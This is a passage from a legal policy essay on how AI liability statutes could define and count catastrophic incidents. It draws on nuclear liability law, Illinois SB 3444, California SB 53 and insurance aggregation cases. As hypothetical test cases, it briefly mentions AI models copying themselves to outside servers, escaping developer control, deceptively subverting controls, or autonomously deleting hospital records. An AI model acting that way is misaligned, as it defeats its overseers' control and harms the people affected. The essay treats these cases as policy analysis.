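|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | Projected whole-body dose above 20 rem, a corresponding organ dose, or contaminated property | Deaths or hospitalizations, or estimated financial losses |
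| Option 1 | Whole-body dose above 5 rem to someone who was or probably will be exposed, a corresponding organ dose, or contaminated property | Five people with doses above 100 rads, $2.5 million of contaminated property, 25,000 person-days of lost work, or 100,000 person-days of ordered evacuation |
| Option 2 | As in Option 1, but for someone who could have been at the site boundary throughout | A combined dose of 100,000 person-rem within 50 miles, or the same property, work and evacuation measures |
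| Option 3 | More than 10 rads in the air over 24 hours, or contamination that makes property unfit for use | None, because the release implies the damage |

The first two options replaced disputed valuations with things officials could count. The NRC assumed that each evacuee lost $25 a day, so 100,000 person-days represented $2.5 million. An order that kept 20,000 people away for five days would meet that measure.

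Commissioner Bernthal, who proposed Option 3, warned that people could influence these counts. Officials might declare an emergency, or avoid declaring one, because of its effect on the waivers, and residents might stay away longer to help reach the threshold. The dose measure in Option 1 was also flawed, because fatal doses to four people would not satisfy it. Bernthal preferred to infer the damage from the contamination, arguing that contamination above 10 millirads an hour would almost always cost at least a few million dollars to clean up.

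Three Mile Island would not have qualified as an ENO under any of the options, because the release was too small. The evacuation measure might not have been met either, since it required an official order and the governor had only advised evacuation.

The NRC received 27 letters, ten of which took a position on whether to change the criteria. Eight opposed any change, on behalf of about 21 organizations that included many electric utilities, while state agencies in Illinois and Mississippi supported a change. A utility official had earlier warned that a lower threshold would raise insurance premiums. The NRC had replied in 1985 that insurers told Congress in 1966 that premiums would depend mainly on claims experience.

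The staff eventually sided with the opponents. In *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, Travers (2000) objected that the first two options could classify an event as an ENO at doses close to those nuclear workers may legally receive. The Commission agreed, and in October 2000 it denied the petition and withdrew the proposal.

One of the NRC's reasons for keeping 20 rem was that a dose of 5 rem would not normally cause symptoms of radiation sickness. That is a weak argument, because the 1985 proposal had put the onset of symptoms at around 100 rads. The objection to Option 3 was stronger, because the statute requires findings of both a substantial release and substantial damage, and the NRC could not let one stand in for the other. For the same reason, only Congress could have made evacuation costs alone enough for an accident to count as an ENO.

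The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also changed its mind about measuring losses, and now thought that experts could produce timely and accurate estimates of property values, lost work and evacuation costs. It cited a 1980 study of the accident's economic effects. Because that study was finished after the event, it is limited evidence that the NRC could make such estimates while lawsuits that depended on them were pending.

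All five commissioners voted for the denial, but several criticized the delay. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Voting Record* (2000), Commissioner McGaffigan called the 21-year wait "embarrassing". James Riccio, an analyst quoted in Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000), said sarcastically that the finding would comfort local residents "now battling cancers". Even with an ENO finding, those residents would have had to show that the accident caused their illness.

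### A physical test for AI

Criterion I allowed a fast answer. Less than four months after the accident, NRC staff believed that doses were far below the thresholds, and the NRC spent most of the following nine months on hearings, comments and checking. A test based on property values or business losses might have had to wait for the outcome of the same lawsuits that an ENO finding was supposed to speed up.

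An AI statute could similarly rely on a fact that investigators can confirm from computer records, such as whether a model had copied itself to servers outside its developer's control. But this test would exclude losses caused by reasonable precautions, much as Criterion I excluded Three Mile Island. For example, if a bank suspended payments for three days because it suspected a rogue agent in its systems, and investigators later found no intrusion, the test would exclude the shops and employees who lost money.

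A statute could cover those losses by accepting an official shutdown order as an alternative trigger, much as the precautionary evacuation clause does for nuclear liability. An order is easy to verify, but Bernthal's warning would still apply. An official deciding whether to shut down a model would know that the order also determined who could claim compensation, and the developer would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

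## Defining an AI incident by size of loss and type of hazard

Nuclear law can cap liability from the first injury because its definition of a nuclear incident covers only harm from a short list of materials. Nobody has found a substance that could limit the definition of an AI incident in the same way. Drafters have therefore combined a hazard condition, which requires the harm to occur in a listed way, with a loss threshold, which sets a minimum number of deaths or injuries or a minimum amount of damage. Illinois bill SB 3444 used both conditions to determine whether a developer could be liable at all.

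### Looking for a counterpart to nuclear material

The most literal counterpart is a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that help determine the model's output for a given input. Like enriched uranium, weights are expensive to make and can be stolen. Because they are stored as a file, an investigator who finds a copy on a server can compare it with the developer's original. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier model safety, unauthorized access to weights is a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or bodily injury (text from the legal research site Counsel Stack).

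A cap based on harm from a model's weights would cover far too much, because everything the model produces depends on them, including a wrong tax calculation or a libelous biography. Limiting the definition to stolen weights would make it too narrow, because it would exclude harm from a model that the developer had deployed itself. Weights also leave no trace in victims. If someone made a pathogen with a model's help and then erased the computer, tests on the victims would identify the pathogen but not the model.

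A legislature could borrow one part of the nuclear approach by listing the models it was worried about, as Congress did with nuclear materials. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 3444 both come close to this by covering models whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in the total, while SB 3444 would also have covered any model with a computing cost above $100 million. A court could check these figures against a developer's records. The thresholds would need regular updating because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. A list of models could settle whether the special regime might apply to a case, but not whether it covered a particular injury.

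A dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide someone through making a nerve agent, is closer to what the nuclear statute means by a hazardous property. Evaluators can test for it before it harms anyone. SB 53 takes this approach in part by listing "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon among its hazards. It excludes information that was publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A court applying that exclusion would have to compare the model's help with what a library or search engine could have provided.

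The definition can't depend only on whether a model has a dangerous capability, though. The skill that lets a model find a flaw in a hospital's software is just as useful to the hospital's own security staff, and every leading model now has it to some degree. A definition that covered all harm from models with dangerous capabilities would include harm from their bad investment advice. The definition would have to require that the harm resulted from the dangerous capability, but it would then miss any danger that evaluators had not thought to test for. Capabilities are also less fixed than the properties of uranium. They depend partly on the tools and instructions a customer supplies, so the same model may be harmless in one company's software and dangerous in another's.

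A test based on autonomous action would cover the cases that ordinary law handles worst, in which no person intended the harm. Computer logs may also record whether anyone approved what the model did. But AI agents now do a great deal of routine work without supervision, so the test would also cover an agent that books the wrong flight. It would exclude an attack by a terrorist who consults a model at every stage, because a person directed it, even though this is one of the harms that legislators fear most. Companies could also influence the result by paying someone to click "approve" on 400 agent actions a day, and a court would then have to decide whether that person's involvement was meaningful.

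None of the three works alone. A definition can combine them, for example by requiring both a covered model and a listed hazard, but it will still cover many small losses that look like ordinary product liability or fraud cases. Most proposals therefore add a loss threshold.

### Trout's Critical AI Occurrence

Trout's 2024 proposal combines several of these tests. It defines a Critical AI Occurrence (CAIO) as an event that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses, and suggests four kinds of criteria for identifying one: a monetary threshold, specific technical failures, the type of threat (such as a biological or nuclear weapon), and the people or objects affected (such as critical infrastructure). Trout gives no figures for the threshold and doesn't say whether an event must meet all the criteria or only one.

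If one criterion were enough, a chatbot's misquoted price on a power company's website might count as a catastrophic incident, because the electricity supply is critical infrastructure. If an event had to meet all four, a poison gas attack in a theater, carried out with a model's help, might not count, because a theater isn't critical infrastructure. A drafter would probably want to require the monetary threshold and at least one other criterion.

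The words "easily could have caused" extend the definition to near misses. Suppose an AI agent gets into a water utility's control system and raises the chlorine dose to a lethal level, but an engineer notices within minutes and only three people fall ill. If the test counted only actual losses, those three would have to prove negligence in an ordinary court. Under Trout's definition, the developer would be strictly liable to them, although it could still argue that they had failed to limit their losses.

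Including near misses costs little because the actual losses are small by definition, and it makes the exact number of victims less important. But "easily" is hard to define. At Three Mile Island, the NRC could work from measured radiation. For the water utility, a court would have to estimate how likely the engineer was to miss the change, and how many people would have drunk the water before someone else caught it. Expert witnesses' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. A technical test, such as whether the agent had actually gained control of the equipment, would be easier to apply.

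Trout's later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), concentrates on a smaller group of events. It examines when insurance makes companies more careful, and sorts accidents by size and by whether they hurt customers ("product accidents") or third parties ("non-product accidents"). The paper uses "catastrophic" for accidents that are infrequent and acute and cost more than $100 million. Its example of a catastrophic non-product accident is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

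Trout argues that competition already gives developers some incentive to protect their customers, who can leave if a product is unsafe. A stranger whose bank account is emptied by a runaway model never chose the developer and has no business to take elsewhere, so liability and insurance matter more for protecting people in that position. Trout therefore recommends that the few developers at the frontier carry insurance for "specific catastrophic risks", with policy limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers would not be allowed to exclude failures of critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction or systemic risks from the widespread use of AI agents.

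This recommendation concerns compulsory insurance and does not redefine the CAIO. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject, although it did not fund the paper. Still, the argument gives a principled reason for leaving routine accidents out of a special regime.

The line between customers and third parties is harder to apply to a single event than to a whole category of accidents. One of Trout's examples of a large product accident is an AI coding agent that introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. The company that bought the agent is a customer, but a traveler stranded when an airline's systems go down is a third party. If a liability statute covered only non-product accidents, the traveler could use its special rules and the company couldn't, even though the same bug caused both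 losses. That may be sensible, since the company could have negotiated a contract with the developer, but it would also mean that only part of a single disaster counted toward the cap.

### What SB 3444 would have covered

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets certain conditions, so the scope of the protection depends largely on the definition of a critical harm.

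The size requirement is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in property". The bill doesn't define a serious injury. A broken leg probably qualifies, but a week of severe vomiting or a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress might not. The property wording seems to cover intangible property such as patents or money in an account. Lost wages and medical bills are harder to describe as damage to rights in property, so an event could cost the public well over $1 billion without meeting this part of the test. The bill also doesn't require the losses to come from a single incident, so a developer could try to add together injuries from unrelated events.

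A frontier model must have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, and the harm must have arisen in one of two ways. One is the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This covers attacks that people direct, but no attack is required. If a group making nerve gas with a model's help accidentally poisoned the other residents of its apartment building, the developer could rely on the bill once serious injuries reached 100.

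The other route is conduct by the model with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a human had done it. The crime has to be one that requires intent, recklessness or negligence, and helping or encouraging someone else's crime also counts. A court would have to imagine a person in the model's place and decide what that person was thinking. Suppose an agent managing a hospital's computers deletes the medication records to free up storage, and 150 patients receive dangerous doses. A human technician who did that deliberately would have committed a crime, but one who misread an instruction might not have, because criminal negligence usually requires much more than ordinary carelessness. The logs may record what the agent did and the reasoning it produced, but criminal law has no settled way to infer a state of mind from either.

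The test would also put the parties in odd positions. The developer would want to persuade the court that its own model had behaved like a criminal, since it would otherwise be liable, while the patients' lawyers would argue that the deletion was a malfunction.

Many very large harms would fall outside both routes. If a gang used a model to plan and carry out a cyberattack on the power grid, with people directing each step, the attack would involve no listed weapon and no autonomous conduct. The same would be true if doctors followed the advice of a defective medical model. In both cases, the developer would face ordinary lawsuits however many people were hurt. The hazard condition therefore made the immunity much narrower than the loss thresholds alone would have.

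The wording may even treat victims of the same event differently. If an autonomous agent started a fire that seriously burned 120 people and destroyed a $10 million warehouse, the burns would be a critical harm. If the court read the definition literally, the loss of the warehouse would not be, because it is far below $1 billion. The warehouse owner could then sue the developer, but the burn victims could not. The drafters probably didn't intend that, and a judge might read "critical harms" to cover all the harm from the fire.

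### An immunity with conditions

SB 3444 didn't contain a cap. It would have exempted developers that met its conditions from all liability for a critical harm, and left other developers' liability unlimited. It wouldn't have given victims compulsory insurance, a fund or relief from proving fault in exchange for their claims. Victims could still have sued the business that deployed the model or the person who misused it, but those defendants might not have been able to pay for 100 serious injuries.

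To qualify for immunity, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, though ordinary negligence wouldn't disqualify it. It must also have published a safety and security protocol, followed that protocol before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at the time of release. If the developer deploys the model itself, the protocol must describe how it will monitor for critical harm after deployment. But the developer is required to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", so one that later neglected its monitoring could apparently keep its immunity unless the neglect was reckless.

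The publication requirements didn't apply if the developer foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by European Union safety requirements, or sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and backed a rival bill, SB 3261. That bill set a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries for reporting catastrophic risks, but had no minimum for harm to children. A developer would have been liable if its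 model caused one child bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities usually disregards the defendant's state of mind, so making victims prove intent or recklessness set "the bar very low" for developers. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it gave developers near-total protection in return for meeting a weak publication requirement. Both criticisms of this exchange seem right. Anthropic's phrase is an exaggeration, because the immunity did not cover reckless developers or most kinds of accident.

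The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate set a committee deadline of March 27 for the bill and extended it three times. The Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, and the record lists no vote on it. Lawmakers passed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

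The new Illinois law requires safety reporting and independent audits. Only the attorney general can enforce it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so it gives injured people no new right to sue. OpenAI has endorsed the framework that Illinois now shares with California and New York. In May, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested that the company had noticed a political shift.

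### The same numbers used for other purposes

MultiState notes that the laws in all three states have nearly identical definitions. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes their common template as effectively a national standard. The template was written for a purpose other than liability, though anyone drafting a liability statute will be tempted to borrow from it.

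California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers use the term when writing the safety frameworks that explain how they assess and reduce such risks, and a rough idea of the scale is enough for that purpose.

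Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same thresholds to limit the government's power to block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to convince a federal court. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the same thresholds and hazards.

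| | SB 3444 (Illinois, not passed) | SB 53 (California, in force) | Anthropic's federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property loss | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Hazards | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; autonomous conduct that would be a crime in a human | Expert-level help with such a weapon; autonomous cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control | Biological weapon; escape from the developer's control; cyberattack |
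| Use of the definition | Whether a developer can be immune | Which risks developers plan for | Whether a court may block a model |

The hazards differ in ways that would matter in a lawsuit. SB 3444 covered any autonomous conduct equivalent to a crime that requires at least negligence, which would include arson and manslaughter, while California lists only a few crimes. California and Anthropic both include a model that escapes human control, whether or not its later conduct resembles a crime. If an escaped model overloaded a data center and the resulting power loss killed 60 hospital patients, the event would easily fit the California hazard. Under SB 3444, even with 100 deaths, the parties would still have had to argue about what crime a human would have committed by doing the same thing.

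TechSpot mocked Anthropic's thresholds, remarking that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem. The complaint is fair when the threshold governs a power to block models, because a high one prevents the government from acting against smaller dangers. In SB 3444, a high threshold would have helped victims, because fewer would have lost their claims. Raising the Illinois bill's threshold from 100 to 1,000 would therefore have made it stricter on developers, while a similar increase in Anthropic's draft would make it more lenient.

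According to Stanciuc, safety advocates made the broader objection that a dangerous model would be harder to stop under Anthropic's draft than under a bipartisan bill already before Congress. The company promised to rewrite the wording on which state laws the draft would override, but that promise doesn't affect the thresholds.

### The hundredth injury

Suppose an autonomous agent seriously injures 99 people through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The developer was negligent but not reckless, and each injury is worth $2 million in damages. Under SB 3444, the developer could be liable for $198 million. If a hundredth person turned out to be seriously injured and the developer had met the bill's conditions, it would owe nothing.

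A defendant normally tries to minimize the injuries, but this one would search hospital records for people who had never sued and hire doctors to testify that those people's injuries were serious. The claimants would dispute injuries unrelated to their own cases. A lawyer representing all 100 people would have a conflict of interest, because proving the 100th client's injury serious would defeat every client's claim. Someone with a borderline injury might do better by describing it as minor and accepting lower damages.

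The count could also change while claims were pending. An early claimant might win a judgment when the count was 80, and a later one might get nothing because several people's conditions had since worsened. Because the bill had no rule for money already paid, developers would have a reason to delay settlements and claimants would have a reason to hurry. A family considering a settlement offer would have to guess how many other injured people would get worse.

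A true cap avoids this problem because the developer's payment rises with the loss until it reaches the limit and then stays there. If L is the total loss for which the developer would otherwise be liable and C is the limit, the developer pays the smaller of L and C. Under SB 3444, the developer pays L below the threshold and nothing once the loss reaches it. The following amounts assume that all the losses are property damage from a listed hazard, that the developer was negligent, and that it met the conditions for immunity.

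| Total loss | Developer pays under SB 3444 | Developer pays under a $1 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| $990 million | $990 million | $990 million |
| $1.01 billion | $0 | $1 billion |
| $5 billion | $0 | $1 billion |

With a loss of $1.01 billion, victims sharing $1 billion would each receive about 99 percent of what they had lost, but under SB 3444 they would have received nothing from the developer. This drop in liability would also give a developer less legal reason to spend on precautions against an accident that injured 500 people than against one that injured 50, though it would still worry about its reputation and about being found reckless.

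American nuclear law sets no minimum loss for its liability cap to apply, so defendants gain nothing by proving that an accident was larger than it appeared. Its thresholds apply only to the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," where meeting them helps claimants. Lawyers may still dispute whether there were five hospitalizations, but the injured people benefit if the count reaches five.

### The case for a threshold, and how to repair one

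Copying nuclear law, which has no minimum loss, would be risky for AI because the available hazard conditions are much broader than a list of radioactive materials. Without a minimum, an AI agent's theft of $300 from an online shopper could count as an incident because it would be autonomous conduct equivalent to a crime. The shopper might then have to bring the claim under the special regime, with its federal procedure and single liable party. A threshold keeps the claim in small claims court, where the shopper can sue the business that ran the agent.

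Keeping ordinary losses in ordinary courts also preserves the incentive for everyone other than the developer to be careful. If channeling applied to every AI error, a clinic that installed a diagnostic model carelessly could leave the developer to pay for its mistakes. The argument for accepting this is stronger for very large accidents, because victims need one solvent defendant and insurers need to know who is liable. For a single misdiagnosis, existing malpractice law already provides a defendant who is usually insured.

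Trout also argues that if a law required many businesses to carry modest insurance against all kinds of AI harm, insurers would spread their attention across thousands of small policies. Trout expects them to wait for claims and then adjust their prices, which works tolerably for frequent losses but poorly for a disaster that has never happened. An insurer that covered only catastrophes at a few companies would have a much stronger reason to study how such a disaster might begin. This is a prediction about a market that barely exists, though nuclear insurers do inspect plants and recommend safety improvements.

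The main fix is to ensure that victims never lose their whole claim because an incident reaches the threshold. If 100 serious injuries gave victims access to strict liability and a guaranteed fund, the hundredth injury would improve the other 99 victims' chances of compensation. The cap would still apply, but it would threaten that compensation only if it were close to the total claims at the threshold. With claims of $2 million each, 100 injuries come to $200 million. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level beyond which a higher cap would probably not make developers more careful, and even a $10 billion cap would be fifty times the claims at the threshold.

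Some disputes would remain. Claimants with a strong negligence case against a deployer might still prefer to stay below the threshold, and the developer would want to keep its defenses. But much less would be at stake than if claimants could lose all compensation, and the parties would be arguing from their usual positions.

Drafters could also make the count harder to dispute by counting hospitalizations, as the nuclear criteria do, instead of an undefined "serious injury". They might count only hospitalizations longer than 48 hours. This would misclassify some people, including those with psychological injuries who were never hospitalized. If crossing the threshold only adds to victims' rights, a crude count is tolerable as long as the statute lets people outside the count claim for their own losses. In SB 3444, the same crude count would have determined whether the developer paid anyone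 at all.

A legislature could also set a different minimum loss for each hazard. California's SB 53 does something similar in its definition of critical safety incidents. Loss of control of a frontier model counts if it causes a single death or bodily injury. A model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls can count without any injury if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. California can set low minimums because the consequence is only a report. But a low minimum for loss of control would also suit liability, since a model escaping its developer's control is unlikely to be confused with an everyday software fault. A legislature could apply the special regime to loss of control from the first injury and keep a threshold of $100 million or more for broader hazards such as autonomous theft.

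The cap could then apply to every event that met a hazard condition, with no minimum loss. The thresholds would determine only when developers lost their defenses and when claims against other companies had to stop. Any injury threshold should come with a money threshold well below the cap, because a cyberattack that emptied thousands of bank accounts could cause losses above the cap without hospitalizing anyone.

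## Deciding whether many harms are one incident

Loss thresholds and caps both apply to an incident, so a court has to decide which injuries make up one incident before it can use either. Suppose thousands of pharmacies use one general-purpose model to turn prescriptions into dosing instructions. On March 1 the developer releases an update that makes the model misplace a decimal point on a small share of labels, so a child who should take 2.5 milliliters of a medicine takes 25. The developer withdraws the update six weeks later. By then 20,000 patients have suffered serious injuries, 300 of them fatal, but no pharmacy has had more than one case. The claims average $1.5 million and total $30 billion.

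### Why the count matters twice

If each pharmacy's mistake is a separate incident, no incident involves more than one death, far below a threshold of 50 or 100 casualties. If the faulty update is the incident, its 300 deaths exceed either threshold. A patient's right to use a special liability regime could therefore depend on what happened to other patients in other cities.

The count also determines how many caps are available. With one incident, the patients share a single cap of $15 billion and each receives half of their loss, or $750,000 on an average claim. If the developer had instead sent the update to half of the pharmacies on March 1 and to the rest two weeks later, and a court had counted two equal incidents, each would have $15 billion of claims and its own $15 billion cap. Every patient would then receive the full amount, and the developer would pay twice as much for the same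 injuries.

The two incidents may cause different losses, and the cap applies to each separately. With a $15 billion cap and claims of $24 billion from the first wave and $6 billion from the second, the developer would pay $15 billion plus $6 billion, or $21 billion. First-wave patients would recover 62.5 percent of their losses and second-wave patients would recover all of theirs, only because the second group's pharmacies received the update later.

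Patients would therefore want a court to count their injuries as one incident when testing the threshold and as separate incidents when applying the cap. Insurance claimants have argued both ways for similar reasons. Larry Silverstein, whose company leased the World Trade Center, argued that its destruction in 2001 was two occurrences so that he could collect his policy limit twice. Covéa, an insurer of British nurseries, argued that months of COVID-19 closures were a single catastrophe, because its reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves, paid only for losses above £10 million per catastrophe.

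### One attack or two

In July 2001, Silverstein's company bought about $3.5 billion of cover "per occurrence" from about two dozen insurers. The loss far exceeded that, so counting the attacks as two occurrences would have raised the most the company could collect to about $7 billion. On September 11, only one insurer had issued a final policy. The others had issued binders, which are temporary contracts, and the courts had to work out which definition of "occurrence", if any, each binder had adopted.

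Three insurers had relied on a form from Silverstein's own broker, which grouped together all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes", over whatever period or area they occurred. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, Chief Judge John Walker (2003) held that two hijacked planes crashing sixteen minutes apart under one coordinated plan were at least a series of similar causes. The crashes were therefore one occurrence under the form, and a jury did not need to decide the question.

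A fourth insurer, Travelers, had used its own form, which did not define "occurrence." Walker found no settled meaning in New York law and concluded that reasonable jurors could find either one occurrence or two. In December 2004 a jury decided that there had been two under the Travelers wording. The verdict applied to nine insurers, and it was worth up to $1.1 billion more to Silverstein, according to Pasich (2005) in *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision*. Another jury had found a single occurrence for insurers that used the broker's form. An appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006, and Insurance Journal (2006) put Silverstein's total entitlement at about $4.6 billion. The insurers later settled for $2 billion, according to the London law firm BLG (2007).

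The litigation is strong evidence for defining the word. Under the broker's definition, a judge could decide without a trial, but where the term was undefined, jurors had to work out what people negotiating by email that summer had intended. A court interpreting an AI statute would have no such emails and would have to consider the law's purposes. A cap is meant both to get victims paid and to limit what developers owe, and those purposes support different counts of incidents.

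Walker also explained why precedents from liability insurance may not suit property insurance. For liability policies, New York courts consider the event that makes the insured liable, not the earlier causes of that event. In a 1959 case, two walls built by the same contractors collapsed 50 minutes apart during heavy rain. The insurer argued that the rain made the collapses one accident, but the court found two, because the contractors were liable for their walls and had no control over the weather. Walker noted that counting a separate occurrence for each claimant also helps compensate injured people who had no say in the policy's terms.

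A cap on AI liability is more like the walls case than the towers case, because the pharmacy patients also had no say in the cap's terms. If the developer is liable for releasing the update without proper testing, that suggests one incident, because it released the update once. Strict liability would make the question harder. It doesn't require a careless act, so the only events left to count might be the patients' individual injuries.

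### Time, place, cause and intent

English courts and arbitrators usually decide whether many harms are one incident by considering four "unities": time, place, cause and intent. They trace the test to an arbitration award, Kerr (1972), in *Dawson's Field and Cairo Excess Loss Reinsurances*. On September 6, 1970, Palestinian guerrillas hijacked three airliners in a coordinated operation. They flew two to Dawson's Field, a desert airstrip in Jordan, and blew up the third, a Pan Am jumbo jet, soon after it landed in Cairo. Three days later they hijacked a British plane and took it to Dawson's Field. On September 12, after negotiations stalled, they blew up all three planes there within minutes of each other.

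Kerr decided that the three explosions in Jordan were one event because they followed from a single decision to destroy the planes together. That event included the British plane, although it was a late addition to the plan. The explosion of the Pan Am plane in Cairo was a separate event, even though that plane had been part of the plan from the beginning.

The test has produced some fine distinctions. When Iraqi forces captured Kuwait's airport in August 1990, they seized 15 Kuwait Airways planes, and an English judge treated the loss of all 15 as one occurrence. The invasion also stranded a British Airways plane there, but another judge refused to group its loss with the others, according to the law firm CMS's *Aggregation of losses arising out of the invasion of Kuwait*. The Iraqis had not meant to keep that plane permanently, and the airline did not lose it until the fighting destroyed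 it about six months later.

England's High Court also considered the attacks on the World Trade Center in *Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance Company Ltd v Heraldglen Ltd & Ors* (2013), a case about reinsurance for losses that included the liabilities of the airlines and their security companies. Three arbitrators had found that the attacks were two events, because there had been two successful hijackings and the towers "did not stand or fall together". They accepted that both hijackings belonged to one plot but held that a plot is not an event. Mr Justice Field upheld their decision.

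Three years later, the same court upheld a different panel's finding that the attacks were one event, as Addleshaw Goddard's *Simmonds v Gammell* (2016) recounts. According to another law firm's note, HSF Kramer's *WTC and aggregation* (2016), this panel was entitled to ask simply whether there would have been any claims but for the attacks. The court called the unities "merely an aid". Both results could stand because judges hearing such appeals can correct only mistakes of law, and counting events is largely a matter of judgment. Insurers can tolerate inconsistent results because they can rewrite their contracts the next year, an option that thousands of injured patients would not have.

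The pharmacy patients' injuries share a cause, but they are spread over six weeks and 20,000 places, and nobody intended them. Kerr wrote, in a passage that the High Court quoted, that whether many losses are one event depends on "the position and viewpoint of the observer". Later English cases put the observer in the position of the insured. Here that would presumably be the developer, who would see one bad release where someone in a pharmacy would see one bad label. The arbitrators' point about the towers also favors a single event, because without the update none of these patients would have been hurt.

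Treating the release as the event also fits the usual English definition. In 1996 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, described an event as something that happens at a particular time, in a particular place and in a particular way, as BLG reports. The developer released the update at a recorded minute, from its own servers. The harms to the patients therefore probably count as one event, but a lawyer could make a respectable argument for 20,000 events, based on when and where each patient was harmed.

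Some policies avoid the unities by grouping losses by cause instead of by event. CMS's *Reinsurance* describes equipment damaged over 18 months by thieves and vandals who were probably acting independently. Under an "any one event" clause, the reinsurers could have treated each theft separately. The contracts instead grouped losses from "one source or original cause", which left open whether the losses shared a cause such as poor security. Similar wording would easily group the pharmacy patients' injuries into one incident, but it might also include injuries from every other product the developer tested hurriedly.

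### The pandemic as one catastrophe

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the nurseries that Covéa insured closed on March 20, 2020, and stayed closed until July. Covéa paid for their lost income and then claimed on its reinsurance, which covered losses "directly occasioned by one catastrophe". About £69 million was at stake (Barnard, 2024, *Reinsurer Loses Appeal Over £69M COVID Catastrophe Claim*). The reinsurer, UnipolSai, argued that a catastrophe has to be sudden and violent and cause physical damage (4 Pump Court, 2024, *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance*, a summary by a set of barristers). It considered COVID-19 an ongoing state of affairs.

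Mr Justice Foxton ruled for Covéa, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision in *UnipolSai v Covéa* in September 2024. HFW's *Reinsurance "catastrophes" and "hours clauses"* (2024) sets out Foxton's guidance. A catastrophe must be capable of directly causing the individual losses. It must also be a coherent and identifiable happening that brings a large change for the worse, and it should be possible to say roughly when it began and ended. High losses alone don't make a happening identifiable. Foxton thought the surge of Covid-19 cases in Britain just before the closures met this description.

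The word "catastrophe" mattered a great deal because the reinsurance contract used it rather than "event" or "occurrence", so the courts applied the unities generously, if at all. BCLP's *The COVID-19 pandemic and catastrophes in reinsurance contracts* (2024) notes a "marked difference" from the result in *Stonegate*, an earlier pandemic case where the policy did use those two words.

Foxton's guidance would suit a faulty update, which begins with its release and ends with its withdrawal. It would also exclude a year of unrelated mistakes, because only their total cost would connect them. However, Foxton was interpreting one kind of reinsurance contract and did not offer the guidance as a general definition.

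The contract also had an "hours clause", which limits how long one loss occurrence can last. The limit was 72 to 504 hours for listed perils such as hurricanes and floods, and 168 hours, or one week, for anything else. UnipolSai argued that Covéa could therefore claim only for the first week of lost income. The judges held that each nursery's loss first occurred when it had to close, and that all the income it lost afterward counted as part of the loss on that date. On UnipolSai's reading, the reinsurance would hardly ever have paid, because a week's lost income would rarely exceed £10 million.

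The same clause would treat the pharmacy patients differently, since they took their first wrong doses on different days. Six weeks of injuries would fall into six one-week windows, each with its own $15 billion cap, for a total of $90 billion. Everyone would be paid in full as long as no week produced more than $15 billion of claims. The developer would also have a strong reason to withdraw the update quickly, because each extra week would expose it to up to another $15 billion of claims. But if a threshold of 50 deaths applied to each window, claims from the families of people who died in a week with only 40 deaths would not meet it.

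### What "same origin" could mean for AI

A drafter might instead borrow from the nuclear treaties, which combine occurrences "having the same origin". For radioactive material, the origin is usually one reactor or shipment, but for AI it could be the model's weights, a defect, an update, an attacker or the developer.

To compare them, suppose that three other things go wrong in the same year. The March update also makes the model send some bank transfers to the wrong accounts. A copy of the updated model that a hospital chain fine-tuned keeps misplacing decimal points until June. A separate image model from the same developer misses tumors on scans.

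| Common origin | Bank transfers | Hospital chain's copy | Missed tumors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Same incident as the pharmacies | Probably separate, because fine-tuning changed the weights | Separate |
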